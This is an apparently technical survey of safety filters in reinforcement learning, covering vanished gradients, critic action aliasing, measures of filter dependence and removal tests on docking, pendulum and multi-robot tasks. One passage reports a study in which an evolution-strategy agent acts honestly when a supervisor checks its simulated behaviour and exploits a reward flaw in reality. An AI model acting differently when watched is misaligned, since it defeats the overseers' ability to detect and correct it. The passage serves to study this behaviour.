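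$$J = I - \frac{a a^\top}{|a|^2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad Ja = a - \frac{a\,(a^\top a)}{|a|^2} = 0.$$

Moving the proposal further beyond the limit, or part of the way back towards it, doesn't change the executed action, but moving it along the limit shifts the executed action by the same amount.

Suppose the robot moves in a plane, with the wall 2 metres to its east. The normal is $(1, 0)$ and the filter caps eastward speed at 2 metres per second, so a proposal of 3 metres per second east and 1 north becomes 2 east and 1 north. If the critic estimates that the value would rise by 5 per unit of eastward speed and 0.4 per unit of northward speed, multiplying by $J$ turns this gradient of $(5, 0.4)$ into $(0, 0.4)$. The policy can still improve its northward speed, but it gets no gradient for its eastward speed, which is the one that would cause a crash. In the one-dimensional example $J$ is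 0, so the policy gets no gradient while the filter is active.

*Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact formula for a control barrier function filter with one constraint, including versions that penalize changes to some controls more than others. Differentiating the formula shows that the gradient vanishes along the direction of the filter's correction, even when the penalty weights change that direction.

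Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020) showed in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* that, in the general case, the gradient of the projected policy is the gradient of the original policy multiplied by a matrix $M$. For linear limits, $M = NN^\top$, where the columns of $N$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the directions that the active limits leave free. With a single limit, $M$ equals $J$. Each additional independent limit removes another direction, and when the limits block every direction, $M$ is zero.

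Gros and colleagues also show that leaving out $M$ generally biases the gradient, so the vanished gradient is the correct one. It is zero in the unsafe direction because the filtered policy's return doesn't depend on how far a proposal exceeds the limit. A more accurate estimate of the same gradient would therefore not teach the policy to make safer proposals.

### The same flatness in the critic

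Engineers can avoid differentiating through the filter by leaving it in the environment and training the critic on proposed actions. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) show that the information is then lost in the critic instead. All unsafe proposals that the filter maps to the same safe action have the same value, an effect they call action aliasing. A perfect critic's value estimate therefore stays constant along the direction of the correction.

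Markgraf and colleagues prove that the optimal value is the same whether the filter is part of the policy or part of the environment. For algorithms with random policies and a critic that estimates only the value of states, such as advantage actor-critic (A2C), the two arrangements also produce identical updates. The updates differ for TD3, whose policy is deterministic. In tests on four simulated tasks with seven training runs each, TD3 with the filter inside the policy did slightly better on a pendulum but clearly worse on a quadrotor, a navigation task and a building's energy management, partly because several runs failed to converge. Markgraf and colleagues attribute this to errors in the critic. When the filter is in the environment, an imperfect critic can give different values to proposals that the filter maps to the same action, so it can still move the policy, whereas the Jacobian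 of a filter inside the policy removes that gradient every time. But nothing ensures that a gradient caused by critic errors points towards safe proposals.

Flatness can also stop a policy from finding a better action. Suppose the robot instead earns reward for staying 1 metre from the wall, so the best speed at that distance is 0. If the policy proposes 3 metres per second, the filter reduces the speed to 1, and the robot moves closer than 1 metre. Lowering the proposal to 2.9 doesn't change the executed speed, so the gradient is zero, even though a proposal of 0 would earn more. Markgraf and colleagues show a similar failure in a single state of the quadrotor task. After 50 updates, a deterministic policy trained with a filtered critic was still proposing an unsafe action, and the projection of that action was not the best safe one. Random exploration can get a policy off the plateau, but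 only if it tries actions below the limit.

A policy trained with a filter can therefore keep proposing unsafe actions. With the filter in place, an unsafe proposal may do as well as the best safe action, or it may do worse but give the algorithm no gradient to follow away from it.

### When projecting a good action gives a poor one

Gros and colleagues also show that projecting the action chosen by Q-learning can make the policy suboptimal. This is consistent with the theorem of Oh and colleagues because the two results differ in whether the learned values include the effect of the filter.

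Suppose two motors share a load and should supply 2 units of thrust in total. The value of thrusts $u_1$ and $u_2$ is

$$Q(u_1,u_2) = -(u_1 - 2)^2 - (u_1 + u_2 - 2)^2.$$

Without a safety limit, the best action is $(2, 0)$, where the first motor supplies all the thrust. If a safety limit caps the first motor at 1, projection turns $(2,0)$ into $(1,0)$, which supplies only half the thrust and has a value of −2. The best safe action is $(1,1)$, with a value of −1, because the second motor supplies the other half. Gros and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the safe action with the highest $Q$, instead of choosing from all actions and then projecting.

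A learner trained in the filtered MDP avoids this loss. It learns that proposing $(2,0)$ is worth −2 and proposing $(1,1)$ is worth −1, so it prefers the second. But it also learns that proposing $(3,1)$ is worth −1, because the filter turns $(3,1)$ into $(1,1)$. The policy therefore has no reason to avoid $(3,1)$, which is three times the permitted thrust.

*Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the critic should train on executed actions instead. This data correctly records what the robot did, but training on it does not make the policy's proposals safe either. In the wall example, the training data at a distance of 2 metres includes only speeds up to 2 metres per second, and within that range faster is better. A network that extends the trend will assign an even higher value to 3 metres per second.

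### How different algorithms respond to overridden actions

So far, the learner has maximised the return it actually receives. Some algorithms optimise a different objective when something overrides their actions. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied this with an extended MDP in which the executed action can depend on the state and on the whole policy. This model covers both safety filters and human supervisors who interrupt the agent.

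They compared four algorithms:

- An evolution strategy tries out whole policies and favours those with the highest total reward. It accounts for overrides fully, because they affect the total.
- Q-learning, when it records executed actions, behaves as if there were no overrides. Its target assumes that the agent will be free to take the highest-valued action in the next state.
- Virtual Sarsa uses the value of a next action drawn from the policy itself, before any override. It also ignores overrides.
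- Empirical Sarsa uses the value of the next action actually executed. It anticipates future overrides but ignores the possibility that something will override the current action.

One of their tests shows the differences. An agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and in either setting it can complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Honest completion gives a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw gives 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. If the agent chooses reality, a supervisor first checks what its policy would do in simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task, with a penalty of 3.

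Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa produced policies that chose reality and tried to exploit the flaw both there and in simulation, so the supervisor kept stopping them. Empirical Sarsa's policy chose the simulation and exploited the flaw there. The evolution strategy found the policy with the highest reward, which behaved honestly in simulation and exploited the flaw in reality. Each algorithm's result was the same in all 100 of its training runs. Langlois and Everitt argue that the Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa policies may be preferable despite their low reward, because they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

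These results depend on the algorithm's objective and on which action is recorded, rather than on whether the algorithm is on-policy or off-policy. Virtual Sarsa, which is on-policy, converges to the same behaviour as Q-learning, which is off-policy. If the action recorded for Q-learning is the one chosen before the override, the override becomes part of the environment and the learned values account for it. With a safety filter, that environment is the filtered MDP, including its ties between actions.

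Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning on executed actions converges to the policy that would be best without a filter, provided that the agent executes every action in every state again and again. A safety filter breaks this condition by blocking unsafe actions, so anyone who plans to remove the filter cannot rely on the result. The robot at the wall, for example, never executes 3 metres per second at a distance of 2 metres, so it has no data on the crash that would follow. The result is more useful for overrides that happen only some of the time, such as occasional interruptions by a supervisor, because the agent then still experiences the consequences of its own choices.

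### States the policy never visited

A filtered policy can also be unsafe because it has no experience of dangerous states, which is a separate problem from indifference between proposals. The robot that always proposes 3 metres per second fails in states it visited during training, which covered every distance from 2 metres down to almost nothing. More visits to those states would not change its proposals, because the reward would be the same.

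The earlier example of a car that needs a distance of $v^2/2$ to stop can also illustrate missing experience. Suppose a cautious filter never lets the car exceed a speed of 2 when it is 8 units from the wall, and the policy has learned to propose only permitted actions. With the filter off, the car behaves as it did in training until something unexpected happens, such as a downhill stretch that raises its speed to 3 at that distance. It needs only 4.5 units to stop, so braking would easily prevent a crash. But the policy has no training data for that speed at that distance, so its network may output anything.

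A perfect filter reduces this problem, because it lets the agent visit every state from which safety can still be guaranteed. Oh and colleagues prove that no policy can guarantee avoiding failure outside $\Omega^*$, so experience there could only make failure less likely. A stricter filter also keeps the agent out of states from which it could have recovered completely. Even with a perfect filter, a policy may reach few states near the boundary if its task rarely takes it there.

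The two problems need different remedies. Correcting indifference requires a training signal that distinguishes safe proposals from unsafe ones that the filter corrects, and states the policy already visits can provide it. To make up for missing experience, the policy needs data from other states, such as simulated episodes that start near the boundary. *FAITH* keeps earlier unsafe and near-boundary records for this reason, but it uses them to train the filter and its safety critic, while the task policy trains only on new records from the filtered system.

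Removing the filter can expose both problems in turn. An indifferent policy proposes an unsafe action in a familiar state, the robot carries it out, and the robot ends up in a state where the policy has never had to act.

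## How is dependence on a filter measured?

Engineers test filter dependence directly by running the same trained policy with and without its filter, usually in simulation. To interpret the result, they also need policies trained without the filter.

### The two-by-two test

Engineers train some policies with the filter and others without it, then test every policy both with and without the filter. The two tests of a policy should differ only in the filter, with the same network, starting states and rule for choosing actions. Hamilton and colleagues tested all four combinations for two-dimensional spacecraft docking. The table gives success rates for their PPO agents with an implicit simplex filter and no penalties.

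| | Run with the filter | Run without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without the filter | 73% | 27% |
| Trained with the filter | 92% | 34% |

In the bottom row, the success rate of the filter-trained agents falls by 58 percentage points when the filter is removed, which measures how much they depend on it. The left column is relevant to engineers who will keep the filter, and it shows that training with the filter raised success from 73 to 92 percent. For engineers who will remove it, the relevant comparison is in the right column, where filtered training did slightly better than ordinary training.

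The top row is a control: agents trained without the filter also did 47 points worse without it than with it. Hamilton and colleagues write that dependence can form only in agents trained with a filter, so by their account this drop is not dependence. The filter enforces a speed limit that tightens near the target, and arriving too fast counts as a crash, so the filter probably helps almost any agent on this task. That leaves about 11 points of the filter-trained agents' drop that training with the filter might explain, and chance differences between training runs could account for some of those.

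Yang and colleagues tested three combinations of training and testing, with and without a filter, on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles. In 1,000 random environments, a policy trained with only the filter succeeded 98.8 percent of the time with it and 38.7 percent without it. An ordinary policy, trained and tested without the filter, succeeded 51.4 percent of the time, so here filtered training left the policy worse on its own. They did not test the ordinary policy with the filter, so it's unclear how much of the 98.8 percent came from training with the filter and how much came from having the filter on during the test.

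### The filter-removal gap

For any measure $M$, the filter-removal gap is the change when the same trained policy runs without its filter:

$$\Delta_M = M_{\text{off}} - M_{\text{on}}.$$

A policy does worse without the filter if its gap is negative for return or task success, or positive for the number of violations per episode or their severity. The gap can be large on one measure and almost zero on another.

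Success is the easiest measure to misread, because many tasks count an episode as a success whatever happened on the way. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, trained three simulated robots to cross a shared space with a filter that prevented collisions. When they removed the filter from a policy trained with SAC alone, the robots still reached 100 percent of their goals, but 98.3 percent of episodes included a collision. (Success in the experiment by Yang and colleagues does cover safety, because a collision counts as a failure.)

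Docking has the same problem. Hamilton and colleagues trained PPO agents with an explicit simplex filter and no penalty. The agents succeeded in 85 percent of trials with the filter and 83 percent without it, and their return was slightly higher without it. Hamilton and colleagues diagnose dependence from a significant drop in return and success, so these agents would not count as dependent, even though they averaged 155 violations per episode without the filter.

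The gap in violations is unknown for these agents, because the paper reports violations only with the filter off and interventions only with it on. The evaluation deducts at least 0.1 for each step over the speed limit and 0.001 for each intervention. With the filter on, the agents averaged 242 interventions, which would account for a deduction of about 0.24, but their average return was −22.5. They were apparently over the limit on many of those steps, so measuring the gap requires counting violations in both runs rather than assuming there are none with the filter on.

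The number of violations per episode also depends on how long the episode lasts. Agents trained on executed-action records with the same filter averaged 18 violations without it, far fewer than 155, but their episodes lasted only 18 steps, so they were in violation almost the whole time. None of those episodes ended in a successful docking.

The severity of violations has to be measured separately from their number. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the largest violation and the cumulative exceedance, which adds up how far the system is over the limit at each step. Suppose a robot must stay 1 metre from a wall. One policy strays 1 centimetre too close for 50 steps, and another strays 50 centimetres too close for one step. Both have a cumulative exceedance of 50 centimetres. The second policy has fewer violating steps, but its largest violation is 50 times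 as big.

Averages can hide rare, severe episodes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends adding worst-case and tail measures for safety-critical tasks, such as the average over the worst 1 percent of episodes. If 990 of 1,000 episodes stay within the limit and the other ten exceed it by 2 metres each, the average exceedance is 2 centimetres over all episodes and 2 metres over the worst 1 percent. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a set of test problems from operations research, warns against combining reward and violations into one score, because this can obscure the trade-off between them.

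### Why interventions do not give the violation rate

It would be convenient to skip the unfiltered run and estimate its violations from the interventions. This works only in a limited way. Start two episodes in the same state with the same random events, one with the filter and one without. They stay identical until the first intervention. If the filter never intervenes, they are identical to the end. So if the filter catches every route to a violation,

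$$\Pr(\text{violation, filter off}) \le \Pr(\text{at least one intervention, filter on}).$$

A policy that triggers the filter in 2 percent of episodes will violate the constraints in at most 2 percent of episodes without the filter. If the policy triggers the filter in every episode, the bound is 100 percent, which places no limit on how often it could violate the constraints.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) presents a training method that records the filter's first intervention as the end of the episode, with a penalty of 1. The paper proves that if the trained policy's return is $\varepsilon$ below the best possible return in that training problem, removing the filter raises the probability of an unsafe outcome, with later outcomes discounted, by at most $\varepsilon$. Engineers rarely know the best possible return, so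 they still need to run the policy without the filter.

The argument also provides a check on the test. In the study by Hamilton and colleagues, one group of agents in three-dimensional docking averaged zero interventions with the filter on and about one violation per episode with it off. If the filter never intervenes, runs with and without it should be statistically the same, so the filter must have missed those violations or used a different criterion from the violation count.

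The number of interventions per episode is a poor measure of how much a policy depends on its filter. One group of docking agents averaged 135 interventions with the filter and 1.2 violations without it, while another averaged 46 interventions with the filter and 357 violations without it. The two groups used different algorithms and filters, but they show that agents can trigger many interventions and still commit few violations when the filter is removed.

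One reason is that many blocked actions would have been harmless, such as those of the robot that always proposed 1.1 times its distance from the wall.

Removing the filter also changes which states the policy visits. When a backup controller slows a spacecraft down, the policy resumes control at a lower speed, where its next few proposed actions may be acceptable. Without that correction, the spacecraft keeps its excess speed and may stay over the limit for many steps, so one intervention can prevent many violations.

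The size of the excess is more informative than the count. For robots whose speed the controller sets directly, Gadipudi and colleagues prove that if an unfiltered policy never breaks the control barrier function's rule by more than $\bar\nu$, then

$$h \ge -\frac{\bar\nu}{\alpha}$$

at all times, provided that the robot starts in the safe set. In the wall example $\alpha$ was 1, and one policy proposed the distance plus 0.1. Its excess is always 0.1, so it can overshoot the limit by at most 0.1 metres. If the engineers had drawn the limit 20 centimetres in front of the wall, the robot would never have touched the wall. The excess has to stay small in the states the unfiltered policy visits, though, and measurements from filtered runs may not cover those.

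### From unsafe steps to unsafe episodes

A small risk per step adds up. If 1 percent of steps are unsafe, independently of one another, the chance that a 100-step episode contains at least one unsafe step is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63.$$

Over 1,000 steps it is nearly certain. To keep 99 percent of 1,000-step episodes free of violations, the risk per step would have to be about 1 in 100,000.

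Real violations are rarely independent of each other. An average of one unsafe step per 100-step episode could mean that every episode has exactly one, or that one episode in a hundred is unsafe throughout and the rest are clean. The average is the same in both cases, so an evaluation should also report the share of episodes with any violation.

### What a clean record can prove

Suppose a policy completes $n$ independent test episodes without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

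$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A thousand episodes without a failure bound the failure rate at about 0.3 percent. Showing that the rate is below 0.01 percent takes about 30,000 such episodes.

Gadipudi and colleagues report that their own policies, trained with the filter and run without it, had no collisions in 1,800 simulated episodes. Pooling all the episodes gives an upper bound of about 0.17 percent on the collision rate. But the episodes cover six settings, with three training runs per setting and 100 episodes per run, so the bound is 1 percent for a single setting and 3 percent for a single trained policy. Tests on real hardware are usually much smaller. In 17 of the team's 18 flights with small quadrotors, every drone reached its goal without contact. One failure in 18 flights is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 24 percent.

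The bound also applies only to the conditions tested. The policies that had no collisions with three robots and four obstacles collided in 7 percent of episodes when the same arena held 16 robots and two obstacles.

### Episodes and training runs

Running more episodes reduces the uncertainty about one trained policy, but it doesn't show how the results would change if engineers trained again with a different random seed, the number that sets the network's initial weights and the random exploration. Yang and colleagues used 1,000 environments, which gives each success rate a margin of error of about 3 points, so the choice of environments doesn't explain the difference between 38.7 and 51.4 percent. But they don't report how much the success rates vary between training runs, and another seed might have changed them by more than 3 points.

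Hamilton and colleagues trained ten agents per configuration and tested each final policy 100 times. They conclude that chance determines whether an agent becomes dependent, and they cite the larger standard deviations without the filter as evidence that some agents did not become dependent. The conclusion is plausible, but the standard deviation of success can't support it, because the mean determines the standard deviation when each trial scores 0 or 1. A success rate of 34 percent always gives 0.47, the figure in their table, whether about a third of the agents always succeeded or every agent succeeded about a third of the time. Separate results for each seed would distinguish these two cases.

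The zero-failure formula also applies to training runs. If three out of three runs produce a safe policy, up to 63 percent of all runs could still produce an unsafe one. With ten out of ten, the figure is 26 percent. These numbers matter for claims about a training method, but an engineer deploying one particular policy needs many episodes with that policy.

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) gives some guidance on how many seeds a comparison needs, based on training a range of algorithms with 20 seeds each on eight simulated tasks. The margin of error on the final score was about 90 percent of the mean with two seeds, 40 percent with three and 22 percent with five, and it shrank slowly after that. On two tasks the margin was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first runs happened to agree. These figures are for scores in general, and the gap between results with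 and without a filter may vary more or less.

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* uses ten seeds per method and 1,000 test episodes per seed, and reports the safety rate of the worst seed. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) shows why results for each seed are useful. It tested whether signals from a vision-language model made a standard safe-learning method safer on a simulated driving task. The overall rate of catastrophes fell from 13.2 to 12.7 percent, but it rose in two of the six matched pairs of training runs. The episodes were not matched because the simulator could not repeat starting states. Using the same starting states with and without the filter removes one source of noise from the filter-removal gap.

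### Unfair comparisons

Hamilton and colleagues found easier starting states and one-sided tuning in published studies. Some comparisons also made the ordinary agents learn to recover from failures that should have ended the episode. If a simulated vehicle can keep driving after a crash, an ordinary agent has to learn what to do next, while a filtered agent never crashes and only has to learn the task.

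Many studies also reported only one training run, which lets researchers choose a favorable one. In their own experiments, Hamilton and colleagues used the same starting states for every agent, ended pendulum episodes at the first violation, and used established settings for each algorithm.

Unequal tuning alone can determine which method scores higher in a comparison. On a task where a robot pushes a block past hazards, Tomilin and colleagues lowered one general PPO setting, the limit on how far each update can move the policy, from 0.3 to 0.1. The rewards of three safe-learning methods rose from between 25 and 34 to about 81, higher than that of a method that had previously outscored them.

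These practices distort comparisons between policies trained with the filter and policies trained without it. They have less effect on the filter-removal gap of a single policy, because the runs with and without the filter use the same trained network.

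## What happens when the filter is switched off after training?

Some researchers treat a filter as a temporary training aid. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025), which covers agents that can misread their surroundings, states that "once an optimal policy is learned, the shield may be discarded", but that it can stay on as a run-time monitor if the policy has no safety guarantee. In experiments that removed a filter after training, some policies behaved as before, while others crashed in most episodes.

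### Removing an action mask

Huang and Ontañón (2020) ran an early removal test with a preemptive filter in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*. They trained PPO agents on μRTS, a simple real-time strategy game in which a worker earns 1 point for harvesting a resource and another for bringing it back to base. At each step, the agent picks a location on the map and gives an order to the unit there. Usually only 2 locations hold a unit it can command, out of 16 on a 4-by-4 map or 576 on a 24-by-24 map. During training, a mask blocked the other locations. It did not cover every part of an order, so the agents could still give some invalid orders.

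With the mask on, the agents earned 40 points per game on every map. Without it, they earned 33.5 on the smallest map, 25.9 on a 10-by-10 map and about 17 on the two largest. On the 24-by-24 map they picked an invalid location about 150 times in a game of at most 200 steps. These figures are averages over only four training runs.

In a small example from the paper, a policy gives four actions equal scores of 1, so each has a probability of 25 percent, and the third action is invalid. Suppose the policy picks the first action and earns a reward of 1. An ordinary update changes the four scores by 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. The masked update changes them by 0.67, −0.33, 0 and −0.33, so the invalid action keeps its score while the two valid actions the policy didn't pick lose some of theirs. Without the mask, the updated policy would pick the invalid action 23 percent of the time and each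 of those two valid actions only 16 percent.

Even so, the agents kept some of what they had learned after the mask was removed. On the largest map, they selected a valid unit in roughly a quarter of the steps of a full-length game, whereas random choices would do so less than once in 200 steps. Huang and Ontañón also trained agents without a mask and deducted points for invalid actions. On the three larger maps, those agents never averaged more than 1 point, far below the agents trained with a mask and then run without it. On the smallest map, however, the best of them earned the full 40 points.

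The game discards an invalid order, so each mistake wastes only a turn. A robot would carry out an unsafe action, and a single one could cause an accident.

Training without a mask also has a drawback. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) describes how updates that discourage an action where it is invalid spread through the shared parts of the network and can suppress the same action in unvisited states where it is valid. Leaving the mask out of training therefore doesn't guarantee a policy that works without one.

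### 880 agents, with and without the filter

Hamilton and colleagues ran a much larger test in 2022 with post-posed filters. They used PPO or SAC to train agents to keep a pendulum upright or to dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. Some agents trained with no filter. Others trained with a filter alone, a filter and an intervention penalty, or a filter and executed-action records. In docking, another group trained with no filter but with a penalty for breaking the safety rules.

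The pendulum experiments used one filter, an implicit simplex filter, which switches to a backup controller. The docking experiments used four filters, which were explicit and implicit versions of the simplex filter and of the active set invariance filter (ASIF), which makes the smallest sufficient correction. In total, there were 88 configurations with ten random seeds each, or 880 agents. The team tested every final policy 100 times with the filter and 100 times without it.

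In docking, the spacecraft starts at rest 100 to 150 metres from its target. It must come within 20 metres of the target at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and arriving faster counts as a crash. The filter enforces a speed limit of 0.2 metres per second plus about 0.002 for each metre of distance, or 0.41 at 100 metres and 0.24 at 20. Hamilton and colleagues refer to two papers led by their co-author Kyle Dunlap for the reasons behind this limit, *Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Safe Satellite Docking* and *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021). The second defined the four types of filter for three-dimensional docking and compared their computing time.

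The table gives the docking results for PPO agents trained with a filter. Each pair of percentages is the success rate with the filter on, then off. The violations are averages per episode with the filter off.

| Task and filter | Success, no penalty | Violations, no penalty | Success, with penalty | Violations, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D, explicit simplex | 85% → 83% | 155 | 88% → 89% | 1.2 |
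| 2D, implicit simplex | 92% → 34% | 148 | 73% → 46% | 148 |
| 2D, explicit ASIF | 96% → 23% | 127 | 93% → 80% | 153 |
| 2D, implicit ASIF | 96% → 19% | 115 | 95% → 77% | 156 |
| 3D, explicit simplex | 60% → 55% | 134 | 94% → 93% | 1.0 |
| 3D, implicit simplex | 50% → 44% | 152 | 89% → 92% | 1.2 |
| 3D, explicit ASIF | 68% → 54% | 133 | 89% → 89% | 6.0 |
| 3D, implicit ASIF | 3% → 0% | 90 | 3% → 0% | 78 |

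Hamilton and colleagues conclude, mainly from results with the implicit simplex filter, that agents sometimes learn to depend on the filter. In 2D docking, success fell sharply without the filter, whether or not the agents had trained with a penalty. In 3D docking, success stayed at about 90 percent for the penalised agents. Removing the filter made no difference on the pendulum.

On the pendulum, trained agents rarely needed the filter. PPO agents trained with the filter and no penalty averaged zero interventions in the final tests, as did agents trained without one. The reward is highest when the pendulum is upright, far from the angle limit, so a policy that does the task well is also safe. With SAC, the averages imply that the pendulum tipped too far in one unfiltered episode out of 1,000. The penalised 3D agents also rarely needed the implicit simplex filter, which intervened about once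 in 1,000 episodes.

For at least one group, the violation counts contradict Hamilton and colleagues' claim that chance determines which agents become dependent on the filter. The penalised 2D agents with the implicit simplex filter averaged 148 violations per unfiltered episode, with a standard deviation of 40. If one of the ten agents had never broken the speed limit, a tenth of the episodes would have had zero violations, and the standard deviation would have been at least a third of the mean, or 49. So all ten agents broke the limit without the filter. With the filter on, their average return was positive, so they can have averaged only a few violations, because each one lowers the return by at least 0.1.

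### Docking while speeding

The 2D agents trained with the explicit simplex filter and no penalty still usually docked after the filter was switched off, but they averaged 155 violations in episodes of 230 one-second steps, or about two-thirds of the time. Even from 100 metres, the closest starting distance, a spacecraft flying at the speed limit needs about 250 seconds to come within 20 metres, so the agents were flying too fast for most of the approach and usually slowing down in time to dock. The penalised agents averaged about one violation and 703 steps per episode.

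*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) reports a similar result from a later test on real robots. Policies that had learned by imitation completed their tasks about 80 percent of the time with or without a filter, but without it they were in an unsafe state 56 percent of the time and broke a constraint in every run. This confirms that a policy with a high success rate can still be unsafe, but it isn't evidence that training with a filter causes dependence, because these policies had learned by imitation.

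The unpenalised ASIF agents in 2D are closer to the robot that proposes 3 metres per second at every distance from the wall. With the filter on, they docked in about 330 steps, close to the 310 that the speed limit allows from 125 metres, the middle of the starting range. They kept commanding more speed, and the filter held them near the limit by correcting their actions on 88 percent of steps. Without the filter, their episodes lasted about 130 steps and only about a fifth ended in a successful docking. In most of the others, the agent presumably arrived too fast.

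### How much of the drop comes from filtered training?

Agents that never trained with a filter are the control, as in the two-by-two test. This table gives the drop in 2D success, in percentage points, when the filter is switched off.

| Filter used in the test | Agents trained without a filter | Agents trained with it, no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit simplex | 12 | 2 |
| Implicit simplex | 47 | 58 |
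| Explicit ASIF | 24 | 73 |
| Implicit ASIF | 29 | 77 |

The ASIF results are much stronger evidence of dependence than the implicit simplex result, because the filter-trained agents lost about 48 points more than the others. Their success rate could fall further because it started higher, at 96 percent with the filter on. But without the filter they did no better than agents that had never had one, so filtered training had only taught them to dock with the filter's help.

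The 3D results do not show the same effect. For the two simplex filters and the explicit ASIF filter, the drop was within 2 points of the drop for agents trained without a filter.

Small differences between groups deserve little weight. Hamilton and colleagues report a separate group of ordinary PPO agents for each filter. These agents train without the filter, so when they are also tested without it, all four 2D groups should do equally well. Their success rates were 47, 37, 27 and 20 percent, so chance or some unreported difference between the groups can move the average of ten agents by more than 25 points. The same could easily explain why, without the implicit simplex filter, the penalised agents succeeded 46 percent of the time and the unpenalised ones 34 percent.

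### Training on the corrected action

PPO agents that stored the executed action did badly without the filter. On the pendulum, their average return was 851 out of a possible 1,000 with the filter on and 307 with it off. The return per step did not fall, but the pendulum tipped too far after an average of 65 steps, which ended the episode before the full 200.

In docking, these agents' success rate never exceeded 3 percent, even with the filter on, so filter dependence doesn't describe the problem. In 2D, the explicit simplex filter intervened on practically every step, and its average correction was 12.8. Permitted thrusts in 2D can differ by at most about 2.8, so the networks were apparently proposing thrusts far outside the spacecraft's range.

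Limited exploration is unlikely to be the main cause, although Hamilton and colleagues suggest that interventions near the safety limit kept the agents from exploring. In their data, the agents that stored the proposed action trained with the same filter, which still intervened on 69 percent of their steps in the final test, and they docked 85 percent of the time. The two groups differed only in the action they stored. SAC agents on the pendulum did equally well whichever action they stored. Both results fit the earlier explanation that PPO's updates go wrong when the records contain actions the policy did not choose.

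### Which filter, and which algorithm?

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that the explicit simplex filter is best for training. They reason that a simplex filter intervenes only at the last moment, leaving the agent free to explore, while an ASIF filter repeatedly steers it away from the limit and so produces less varied data. The large ASIF drops in 2D fit this explanation, but the implicit simplex results don't. That filter intervened least often of the four, on 28 percent of steps in the 2D tests of unpenalised agents, yet those agents lost 58 points without it.

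The explicit simplex filter may also have produced a small drop because it corrected agents less, which gave them less to rely on. It raised the success of ordinary 2D agents by 12 points, compared with 47 for the implicit version, and the unpenalised agents were apparently speeding even with it on. This would not explain the good results of the penalised agents, though, which obeyed the speed limit almost perfectly without the filter.

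The poor results with the implicit ASIF filter in 3D are part of the case against implicit filters, but they look more like a fault in that one filter than a weakness of implicit filters in general. The filter intervened on every step, and agents did not improve at all while training with it. It cut the success rate of agents trained without a filter from 26 percent to 3 percent. Three groups of PPO agents that had trained with it in different ways had exactly the same average return with the filter on, −10.4772, which suggests that the filter was controlling the spacecraft and the policies had no influence.

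The comparison between algorithms is also hard to interpret. Hamilton and colleagues found that dependence was more common with PPO than with SAC, and that PPO benefited more from filtered training. But SAC agents hardly ever docked. Their best success rate in any configuration was 11 percent, so it had little room to fall. Their return fell more than PPO's did. With the implicit simplex filter in 2D and no penalty, SAC's average return fell from 0.5 to −49 and PPO's from 2 to −22. The return of SAC agents trained without a filter fell nearly as far, from 0.4 to −37.

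Hamilton and colleagues suggest that SAC struggles because it favours unexplored actions, and the filter prevents it from observing the effects of unsafe ones. This may have worsened its performance, but SAC also failed to dock when trained without a filter. A footnote in the paper gives a simpler explanation, that the docking rewards were chosen with PPO in mind.

For a policy that has to work without a filter, Hamilton and colleagues prefer ordinary training with a penalty for breaking the safety rules. PPO agents trained this way docked without a filter in 68 to 93 percent of 2D trials and 79 to 89 percent of 3D trials, depending on the group, with about one violation per episode. However, these agents can break the safety rules while they learn. If training itself has to be safe, Hamilton and colleagues recommend a filter with an intervention penalty.

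### Later removal tests

Many recent papers do not test the policy without the filter, because the filter is meant to stay on after training. *FAITH*, for instance, evaluates only the policy and filter together, as they would be deployed.

Removing the filter after training can have very bad results, as it did for the filter-only policy that Yang and colleagues trained. However, Steven Carr and colleagues have trained shielded policies that stayed safe after removal. In an ablation in *Learning When to Act* (2026) that removed both the filter and the intervention penalty, one measure of how far the system strayed from its target roughly doubled on a cart-pole and tripled on a quadrotor. The ablation does not show how much of that change came from losing the filter.

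The most informative recent test, by Gadipudi and colleagues, changes what Hamilton and colleagues' results seemed to imply about off-policy learning. Gadipudi and colleagues trained robots with two off-policy algorithms, SAC and implicit Q-learning (IQL). Without the filter, the SAC robots collided in 98.3 percent of episodes. Teams of three robots trained with IQL collided in only 8.0 percent, and nearly all of those robots reached their goals.

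The difference comes from how each algorithm treats blocked actions. Gadipudi and colleagues argue that SAC's critic overvalues unsafe proposals because the filter prevents their real consequences, and the policy learns to propose actions that the critic rates highly. IQL evaluates only actions that the robots executed, and trains the policy to imitate those that turned out better than expected. The team also gave extra weight to steps on which the filter had intervened, so the choice of algorithm may not explain the whole difference. Still, the result shows that a policy trained off-policy can come to depend on the filter, and that training with the same filter can produce very different policies.

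IQL's advantage disappeared when Gadipudi and colleagues put 16 robots in the arena without retraining, and both sets of policies collided in every episode. The filter had kept the three robots apart throughout training, so the data contained no crowded states where the robots nearly collided. Learning only from safe actions could not make up for that missing experience.

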